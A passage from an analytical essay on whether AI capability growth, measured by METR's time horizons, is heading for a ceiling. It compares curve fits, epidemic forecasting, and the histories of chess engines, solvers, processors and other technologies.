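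Two years from now, the horizon would be more than eight times as long with a ceiling of a million hours as with a ceiling of 100 hours. Yet a year ago, the horizons would have been nearly the same, at 1.5 and 1.7 hours. Only the 24-hour ceiling would already have slowed growth substantially, by doubling the doubling time. So a chart that shows no slowdown can exclude a ceiling just above the present level, but not one ten times higher.

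The fraction x/K also gives the shortfall from pure exponential growth. A system at 12% of its ceiling is 12% below where it would be without one. With K at 100 hours, that means a horizon of 12 hours instead of 13.6.

### Half a month against METR's margins of error

When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months. Doubling times of 4.0 and 4.5 months both fall within that interval. They differ by about 17 days, and the change of suite alone shortened METR's estimate by twice that, from 165 days to 131.

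The actual comparison is even harder, because METR's figure is an average over several years and a ceiling mainly slows the last part of the curve. With the 100-hour ceiling in the table, the doubling time over the past 12 months averages 4.2 months.

Estimates for single models are also too imprecise to detect the 12% shortfall that a 100-hour ceiling would cause. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) showed that choices about the data can easily move the newest points. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At one doubling every four months, that is nearly three months of progress. METR had also just corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and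 affected earlier ones less. An approaching ceiling would have a similar effect, lowering the new points and leaving the old ones alone, but a 100-hour ceiling would lower them by less than this correction did.

If the estimate for a model can be wrong by a factor of two, a ceiling's effect on that model is smaller than the error until the inflection point. In the example, the inflection point comes in about a year for a ceiling of 100 hours, and in about five and a half years for a ceiling of a million hours. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays it by a little over a year. Averaging over many models reduces the error, but less than it would if the models had taken separate tests, because METR gives them the same tasks and uses the same human times.

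In the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that a logistic curve fits poorly because nothing in the data suggests that growth is slowing. The second is that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second reason is right, but it undermines the first, because it means that a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits just as well as an exponential does. The data cannot show where the ceiling is.

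### Four shapes with the same fit

A reanalysis posted online, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated each model's ability from METR's task results and then fitted four curves to ability over time: a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four did about equally well on a standard score for predicting left-out data and in the accuracy of their probabilities.

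The straight line reached a horizon of one month of human work in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic reached it in November 2027. The S-curve almost never reached it. The forecast of whether AI will ever handle month-long tasks therefore depended on which shape the author chose, and METR's results gave hardly any reason to choose one over another.

The author also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the date the author had assumed beforehand. Extrapolating to a "singularity" therefore has the same problem as extrapolating to a plateau. A METR researcher objected in the comments that the three curved shapes would probably fit the early models badly. The author then added data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the four shapes still scored within about three points of one another.

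### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists have studied the same statistical problem with more at stake and better data. An epidemic grows almost exponentially until something holds it back, and in the spring of 2020 governments wanted to know when that would happen. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the turning point can be calculated in advance, and its abstract opens by saying that it can't.

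The model divides people into those who can catch the disease, those in confinement, those infected, and those who have recovered or died. Confinement slows the spread in every case. If it is stricter than a certain threshold, the number of infected people peaks and falls; otherwise, growth slows for a while and then settles into a second, slower exponential. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so the bend doesn't prove that the epidemic is coming under control.

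The team fitted this model to official Spanish figures up to 29 March 2020, when active cases were still rising. The model matched those figures closely, but its 95% prediction range ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and it gave only a 26% probability of a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, just after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

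To check whether bad data explained the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues also used their own model to generate artificial data without any errors. A fit to the growing phase still left a wide range of possible futures, because exponential growth magnifies small differences in the estimated rates. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow that range. The team made this conclusion the title of their journal paper, *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*.

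Estimates of a ceiling improve quickly once the turning point has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reconstructs the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where a turning point came on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated maximum number of cases was 223. Four days later it was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, with an interval only about three cases wide. The turning points in this outbreak became detectable 5 to 10 days after they happened. This was Toronto's second wave, so the plateau after the first wave had not been the ceiling for the whole outbreak.

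Both lessons apply to AI. A slowdown would not prove that a ceiling is near. Suppose METR's doubling time lengthened from 4 months to 8. That would fit a ceiling of 24 hours, as in the table, and a new exponential that keeps doubling every 8 months equally well. After another year, the horizon would be 21 hours with the ceiling and 34 hours without it, a difference METR could hardly detect. The difference would be clear only after two years, when the horizon would be 24 hours with the ceiling and 96 hours without it.

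AI forecasters have less to work with than epidemiologists, who know how infection spreads and that the number of infected people can't exceed the population. Nobody has a comparable theory of how research turns into AI capability, or a comparable upper bound on that capability. Epidemiologists also get new figures every day, whereas leading AI models appear a few times a year.

### A fitted plateau in June 2025

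Despite these difficulties, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania looked for an S-curve in METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February, used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid, another name for an S-curve, of the form

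h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The number γ is therefore the ceiling, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

METR also considered a sigmoid in its original paper, and put the inflection point far in the future. Given the logistic equation, we should expect that two teams could fit the same kind of curve to much the same data and disagree this widely.

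Ge and colleagues compared several curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. The last column below gives the square root of that figure, which is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning abilities, both sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
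| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning abilities, both flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning abilities, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The sigmoid's error is less than a tenth of the error for METR's exponential, but the authors warn that the two are not directly comparable. They chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise the error in the logarithm of the horizon. The sigmoid also has three parameters to the exponential's two, and all the errors were measured on the same models used to fit the curves.

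### Why raw minutes favour the newest models

Fitting a curve to raw horizons instead of their logarithms gives much more weight to errors on the models with the longest horizons. On the older task suite that Ge and colleagues used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. A curve that gives GPT-4 twice its true horizon misses by 5.4 minutes, which adds 29 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% is off by about 17 minutes, which adds 299, about ten times as much. With logarithms, the twofold miss counts about fifty times as much as the 10% miss.

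A fit to raw minutes therefore depends very little on the years up to 2023 and mainly on the five models from 2025, whose horizons were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. These rise in fairly even steps, like the middle of an S-curve. But the steps are small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's interval for the last model ran from 81 to 411 minutes. When METR remeasured GPT-5 on the new suite, its horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, a bigger change than any of the steps.

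The logarithms of the same five numbers show no slowdown. The numbers rose from 56 minutes in February to 173 in November, doubling about every five and a half months, faster than the seven-month trend in METR's original paper. For the raw minutes to show an inflection point, the monthly gain only has to stop growing.

### The models that came afterwards

The fitted sigmoid has its inflection point in June 2025, when the longest horizons were around 100 minutes. Its ceiling is twice that level, roughly 200 minutes.

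Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had already passed that level. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite. Its interval was very wide, so this point alone would not have settled much. On 20 February, eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon, after the statistical correction in March, was still about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its interval, which Lee gives as 5 hours, is above the implied ceiling.

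Part of the difference could come from METR's change of suite. But scaling the ceiling up by the 55% that GPT-5 gained from the change only raises it to about five hours, and later models went well beyond that. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and said it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. After the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is second-hand, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours derived from Anthropic's internal index.

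Growth in that index also sped up, whereas a plateau would have slowed it. METR examined the index during its review of Anthropic and found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

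In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the Pennsylvania forecast first among premature plateau calls. This is fair on METR's measure, since the levelling-off that the sigmoid implied did not happen. But the failure of one predicted ceiling is not evidence against a higher one, or against a ceiling on abilities that METR's software tasks leave out. Nor does it contradict Naam's data on real work at OpenAI, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

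### Progress as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues had a second model, with a more interesting idea behind it. They divide AI ability into two parts. The base ability comes mainly from pretraining. The reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024. The two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

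For models without reasoning, the last term is zero, so only base ability counts. When each ability is modelled as an S-curve, the inflection point for base ability falls on 21 November 2024, shortly after o1 appeared, and the one for reasoning ability is projected for 6 June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because the second S-curve began rising steeply as the first was flattening.

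The paper includes a theorem about the product of k S-curves that are identical except that their inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single curve. As each curve flattens, the product's growth rate drops by one curve's initial rate. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its final value.

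If three technologies each double the horizon once a year, together they double it every 4 months. The doubling time rises to 6 months when the first is exhausted and to 12 months when the second is. After the third is exhausted, the horizon stops growing.

The theorem is correct, but its assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. If progress has a finite number of sources and each has a ceiling, their product has a ceiling too. The theorem doesn't show how many sources there are or whether researchers will find more. On a logarithmic chart, a pure product of S-curves can only slow down, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024. The two-part model can speed up when a new source appears, because its reasoning term adds nothing until reasoning models exist. A third source could make it speed up again.

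The two-part model has forecast progress better than the single sigmoid, though not well. Its projections were much the same as those of METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off. Continuing that exponential from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about six hours by July. An S-curve has less than one doubling left after its inflection point, so two of them could raise the horizon less than fourfold, to about 25 hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours by February, and if the reports of a working week are right, the best models have now passed the 25-hour limit too. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks have changed, but it is evidence against the model's fitted dates and levels.

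Ge and colleagues' point about breakthroughs still holds. They write that exponential growth will end unless new breakthroughs arrive, and that only someone who knows the field can judge whether they will. Technologies sometimes advance this way. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h and nobody paid for a successor. Anyone who looked only at the record while it was rising would have seen continuous progress and missed that it depended on the next engine.

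But the idea is too flexible to test unless someone states the number of S-curves in advance. If AI keeps improving, a defender can always add another curve and move the plateau to a later date. Lockwood makes a similar complaint about the optimists, who can count every new method as a continuation of the old trend.

The paper's text is more careful than its later title. The preprint calls continued exponential improvement "a plausible viewpoint" and says that data alone can't rule out either alternative. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still describes the aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are. It also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating forecasts, and what happened to the sigmoid is a good argument for them.

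### Epoch's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) answered part of this question. Epoch tested eight curves on four measures: its own capabilities index (the ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to write machine-learning code without outside tools.

Unlike Ge and colleagues, Epoch tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the later ones, and measured the error. Then it added one more model and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each cutoff.

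Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. Two straight lines predicted these best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on an exact growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best, which means steady progress. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, and notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

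Epoch and Ge's Pennsylvania team both traced the recent gains to reasoning models. Epoch treated those gains as the start of a steeper line, while Ge's team treated them as the early part of a second S-curve. The two look alike until the S-curve reaches its inflection point.

Epoch's comparison cannot show or exclude a ceiling, because none of its eight curves has an upper limit.

| Curve | Formula | What it can represent |
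|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump and a change of pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Steady progress or one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | Acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration |
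| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct), c > 0 | Strong acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth to infinity at a finite date |

Epoch included five of the eight, from the log-augmented line down, to represent acceleration. The reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slower pace after a break, but the split showed a faster one. That is good evidence against a slowdown on those three measures up to April 2026. It isn't evidence about a ceiling, because Epoch didn't include a logistic curve, and one with a high K would have given almost the same predictions six months ahead.

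The reasoning split is also a limited guide to the future, because nobody could have put it on the list at the start of 2024, before reasoning models existed. A forecaster today may likewise be missing the next break, whether it speeds progress up or slows it down.

### What a sound test would need

A test for a ceiling should fit the curves on a logarithmic scale, or on an ability scale such as the ECI, so that a 10% miss counts the same for GPT-4 as for the newest model. It should also give less weight to models whose estimates have wide margins of error. Ge and colleagues did neither when they fitted their single sigmoid.

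The test should judge each curve by how well it forecasts models that were not used to fit it, as Epoch did. Castro's team fitted Spain's past data almost perfectly, but the fit allowed very different futures, so a close fit to old data is weak evidence that a curve will forecast well. Longer forecasts can separate the curves better. With the numbers in the first table, a ceiling of 100 hours and no ceiling give forecasts of 52 and 96 hours after one year, a difference within METR's usual error, but 90 and 768 hours after two. The task suite also needs longer tasks as models improve. The suite METR used in March had tasks of up to only about 30 hours, so it could not have distinguished a ceiling of 100 hours from one of 1,000, however long METR waited.

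The candidate curves need to include some with a ceiling, as well as the straight line and the accelerating ones. The online reanalysis of METR's data included one with a ceiling, and the result was a tie. This result is more informative about ceilings than a comparison in which every curve grows forever.

Anyone who claims there is a ceiling should give a range for its value, K. For example, a reliably measured horizon of 150 hours would refute the claim that the ceiling lies between 24 and 100 hours. No chart can refute "it will level off eventually", because K can always be set higher. An optimist can also make a testable claim, such as that K is above 1,000 hours. The result of the test should be the range of ceilings that the data exclude, because a single best estimate of K means very little before the inflection point.

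The range has to come mostly from evidence outside the curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* estimated the final number of cases in Brazil's Zika outbreak, and its estimates settled only once the data had passed the turning point. But mosquitoes carry the virus, and their numbers drop from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. When the researchers fixed it at an assumed date in the preceding months, the estimates converged as they added data. For AI, the equivalent would be independent knowledge of when chips, electricity, data or money will run short.

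## How older software and other technologies stopped improving, or did not

The no-ceiling argument starts with a claim about history, that older tools improved and then levelled off. Earlier technologies are also an obvious place to look for evidence about a distant ceiling, because capability curves can't reveal one.

### An expert system and its 6,200 rules

Expert systems fit the premise best. An expert system is a program made of if–then rules that people write down after questioning specialists. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which parts a customer of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for a working computer. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change.

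Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing about 12 every working day. Most of this work only kept the program up to date with DEC's products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. The program was also too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into modules and let its maintainers specialise.

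A simple model shows how upkeep can stop growth. Suppose the staff can write or rewrite L rules a year, and a fraction c of the existing S rules needs rewriting each year. Then

dS/dt = L − cS

and growth stops when S reaches L/c. With c at one half, the ceiling is twice the staff's yearly output, so a team that can handle 3,100 rules a year can never keep more than 6,200 up to date. A team twice the size could keep twice as many. But if rules become harder to change as they multiply, L falls and the ceiling falls with it.

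XCON therefore supports the claim that some older software hit a limit because it depended on people. But that limit applied to XCON as people constantly revised it. A single version would have gotten worse rather than levelled off, because after a year without updates it would have been wrong about much of DEC's catalogue.

The computer scientist Meir Lehman had described this pattern in the 1970s. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013) gives his original wording. His law of continuing change says that a system in use keeps changing "until it becomes more economical to replace it by a new or restructured system", and his law of increasing entropy says that the system's disorder grows with time. DEC did restructure XCON, rewriting it in RIME, a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier. Wright and colleagues at the telephone company AT&T kept their product facts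 in a separate description that the software checked for contradictions. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, but the team still reported quick, good-quality updates.

The expert systems business never recovered. *AI memories*, a recollection of the industry, attributes this to the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules and to the systems' inability to benefit from data. Today's language models avoid that bottleneck because they learn from text, although a model that is no longer trained also goes out of date.

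### Chess programs from 1951 to 2026

Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the first program that could play a full game to 1951 and finds fairly regular progress since then. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, in which only differences matter. A player rated 50 points above an opponent should score about 57% against them, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best programs had gained around 50 points a year for four decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from faster hardware, though the estimates were noisy.

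Human ability was not a ceiling for chess programs. They took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level and then kept improving, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

With better software, chess computers could have reached world-champion level sooner. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* limited the search of a much later program, Stockfish 8, to what older processors could have managed. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 points with the computing power of a 1994 desktop processor. The author suspects that further gains on such slow machines will be small, because a program can do only so much with so few calculations.

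*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* separates hardware progress from software progress more directly, by comparing Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running the program. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so hardware accounted for three eighths of the total.

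The post attributes 30–50% of the improvement to hardware. It divides the 189 rating points that Stockfish 3 gained from eight times the computing power by the rating gap between the two versions, which was 631 points in Stockfish's own tests and 379 on an independent list. But if the testers ran both versions on equal hardware, the whole gap is due to software, and the 189 points must be added to it to get the total improvement. Hardware's share would then be 23–33%.

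In the same experiment, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points just from running on a faster machine, so even a fixed tool can produce better output from the same input.

Lately the ratings have climbed more slowly. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates each version of Stockfish at three lengths of thinking time:

| Version | Released | Short | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | November 2018 | 3,129 | 3,322 | 3,393 |
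| 12 | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
| 14.1 | October 2021 | 3,448 | 3,579 | 3,606 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

With long thinking times, the chess program Stockfish gained 88 rating points a year between versions 10 and 14.1, but only 11 a year between 14.1 and 18. Part of the early gain came from version 12, which introduced a small neural network to judge positions. Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can beat a perfect player who starts from a drawn position. Most experts think the opening position is drawn, so as programs approach perfection, more of their games end in draws and their ratings get closer together.

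Other measures of the same program show no such slowdown. Stockfish's developers claim gains of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17 and, in the release notes for version 19, also from 2026, up to 44 more. These tests pit a program against its own predecessor, which tends to inflate the gains. Speed may be a better measure. Version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality, according to its release notes. The two releases were 38 months apart, so the time needed halved about every 15 months. Between versions 3 and 13, software improvements alone gave a twofold saving about every 19 months.

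### Solvers, sorting and compilers

A linear-programming solver finds the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits. For example, it can work out how much of each product a factory should make with the machines it has. Grace cites figures from Robert Bixby, who helped create two leading commercial solvers. By 2004, better algorithms had made one type of linear program 3,300 times as fast to solve, and better hardware had contributed a further factor of 1,600. This product line then stalled, with little improvement in its algorithms until 2011.

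Solvers for a related kind of problem, mixed-integer programming, kept improving. Mixed-integer programming adds the condition that some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a company sends. Bixby tested versions of the CPLEX solver from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 such problems, apparently on the same hardware, and the solver's speed roughly doubled each year.

Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) improved more slowly. Engineers use these programs, which decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, to check chip designs. Grace compared 189 problems from consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011 and found that the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. It fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds and by 9% for those that had taken less than one second.

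Progress on a single SAT problem can look very different from the progress of SAT solvers overall. In a table by the researcher João Marques-Silva, one problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, so almost all the possible time savings came in the first two years. Another problem was never solved within the 3,000-second time limit. Solvers overall kept improving because researchers moved on to harder problems, so a chart of any one problem would have been a poor guide to their progress.

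Grace warns that well-known examples may be well known because they improved fast. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduces this bias by collecting 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. A family is all the methods for solving the same problem exactly. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved so much that previously infeasible problems became practical to solve.

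Progress on these algorithms has slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the known families during the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson can't say why. Researchers may have already found the easy improvements or turned to approximate methods, and some algorithms may have reached the theoretical optimum.

Sorting is an example of a task with a theoretical limit. A list of 1,000 items has 1,000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). In the worst case, each comparison of two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons, or about 8,530. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977. No programmer or AI will ever find a comparison method that improves on that worst case by more than about 5%.

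Compilers, which translate the code people write into processor instructions, had more room to improve but did so slowly. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that switching on a compiler's optimisations made typical programs about four times as fast, and that researchers had taken about 36 years to develop those optimisations. At that rate, compilers doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, a rule of thumb that programmers call Proebsting's law. That is about 4% a year, when hardware was gaining about 60%. The estimate is rough because it compares two settings of one compiler, not compilers from different decades.

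### Speech recognition before and after 2012

Speech recognition seemed to have reached a plateau. Grace reports that the speech researcher Roger K. Moore claimed in 2012 that progress was slowing and that error rates for ordinary conversation seemed to be approaching a limit of 20–50%. The computer scientist Ernest Davis saw the same pattern across language and vision software, where a nearly trivial method does fairly well. For example, assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun is right 75–80% of the time. Davis wrote that a moderate amount of work then brings a notable gain, and huge amounts of data and tuning bring a little more, but after that "things get really tough."

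Within about five years, researchers at Microsoft used neural networks, which had replaced the older statistical methods, and reported error rates of under 6% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. The limits Moore and Davis had described turned out to apply only to the methods they knew.

Grace's 2013 report already contained a sign of the change, in an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He wrote that Geoffrey Hinton's team had won an image-recognition contest in October 2012 with an error rate of 15%, when everyone else had 25%. By LeCun's account, the team used his own "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks and a new, extremely efficient version for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week on one machine. So the method that ended the stall had existed for years, and faster computation had made it practical. AI Impacts later noted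 in its summary of Grace's findings that machine learning had generally made more progress by 2017.

This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that a product line will stop improving because one method has plateaued. But the expert-systems business had no comparable revival, so a stall doesn't guarantee that a better method will follow.

### Lines compared with lines

Comparing product lines with product lines, instead of an old version with AI's whole line, gives a different picture from the usual one:

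| Product line | What doubled | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | Speed of the compiled program | 36 years to the 1990s | 18 years |
| Typical algorithm family, a million items | Speed | 1940 to 2019 | 5 years |
| SAT solvers | Speed | 2007 to 2011 | 3.3 years |
| Stockfish, software only | Speed at equal strength | 2013 to 2021 | 19 months |
| Stockfish, software and hardware | Speed at equal strength | 2013 to 2021 | 12 months |
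| Mixed-integer solvers | Speed | 1991 to 2007 | 12 months |
| Leading AI models | METR's 50% time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |

AI has the shortest doubling time, but several older technologies also grew exponentially, some for decades. The units differ, since doubling a program's speed isn't the same kind of gain as doubling the length of tasks a model can do. The AI figure also includes the effect of rapidly growing spending on computing power, which most of the others leave out. These differences make it impossible to say how much faster AI is improving, but they don't make it true that older software improved and then stopped while AI alone keeps growing.

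A stored copy of GPT-4 has improved no more than a stored copy of Stockfish 3, so comparing individual versions doesn't show that AI differs from older software either. People did, however, do nearly all the work of improving older software and other technologies. Whether AI changes that depends on who or what does the research, which can't be determined from the shape of past improvement curves.

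### Airspeed and clock speed

Outside software, some famous trends did level off. The official airspeed record, which rose with each new type of engine, has stood since July 1976, when an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft flew at about 3,530 km/h. Faster flight was already possible. The rocket-powered X-15 had reached more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it didn't count for the same record because a bomber had to carry it into the air first. Flying faster is expensive because, other things being equal, the power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. In a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a smart engineer could have worked out where the last engine type would reach its limit, and that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor.

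Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, levelled off more suddenly. A desktop processor ran at 100 megahertz in 1994, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz ten years later. That is a 38-fold increase, or one doubling every 23 months. At that pace, clock speeds would have reached about 5,500 gigahertz in 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 gigahertz.

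Heat ended the trend. The power that a chip's switching consumes is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is the capacitance of its circuits (how much charge they store for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. As transistors shrank, C fell and engineers could lower V, so they could raise f without producing more heat. By the mid-2000s they could hardly lower the voltage further without the transistors leaking too much current. From then on, raising the clock speed meant a hotter chip. Intel had expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 gigahertz, so even the people who knew the technology best had extrapolated too far.

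Computers kept getting faster even after clock speeds levelled off. In the Stockfish comparison, the 2021 processor was eight times as fast at chess calculations as the 2013 one, although their clock speeds were fairly similar. The newer processor had 16 cores, which work in parallel, and the older one had 4. A forecaster would have been wrong to infer from clock speed that computers had reached their ceiling, or to expect clock speed to keep rising because computing power did.

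### Solar power and birth rates

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. Alexander reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar panel installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. The forecasts repeatedly showed installations levelling off, but actual installations kept growing. The world added roughly 17 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and more than 300 in 2023. This growth came partly from a feedback loop in which manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply as they produce more, and lower prices increase demand.

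The agency's main scenarios assume roughly the policies governments have already adopted or announced, so they are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. But the flat lines misled anyone who read them as forecasts.

Alexander's other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline flattening out while the birth rates kept falling at the same pace. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so any decline must slow eventually, but a demographer can't work out from this when it will. Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off last year, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling. His example has a selection problem, because a chart of countries where the decline continued leaves out any where it flattened as projected.

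The solar and birth-rate forecasters were right that growth or decline has to end at some point, but they predicted the end too early. Intel's engineers made the opposite mistake and expected clock speeds to keep rising for longer than they did. Four cases can't show which mistake is more common, especially since people remember them because somebody was badly wrong.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

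Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour is extremely unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

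The rule follows from an assumption about when we happen to look. Suppose a trend has lasted t years, and these make up a fraction f of its whole life. If we have arrived at a random moment in that life, f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole life is t/f years. The trend will last more than s further years if t/f is greater than t + s, which is the same as saying that f is less than t/(t + s). Because all values of f are equally likely,

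P(the trend lasts more than s further years) = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend's age, t, is seven years. The chance that the trend lasts more than another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or about 22%.

| Further years | Chance that the trend is still going |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 63 | 10% |

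The median remaining life is therefore seven years, but the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances of survival over all future times. For the first S years, this sum is 7 ln(1 + S/7), which grows without limit as S increases because the small chances of very long runs keep adding to it.

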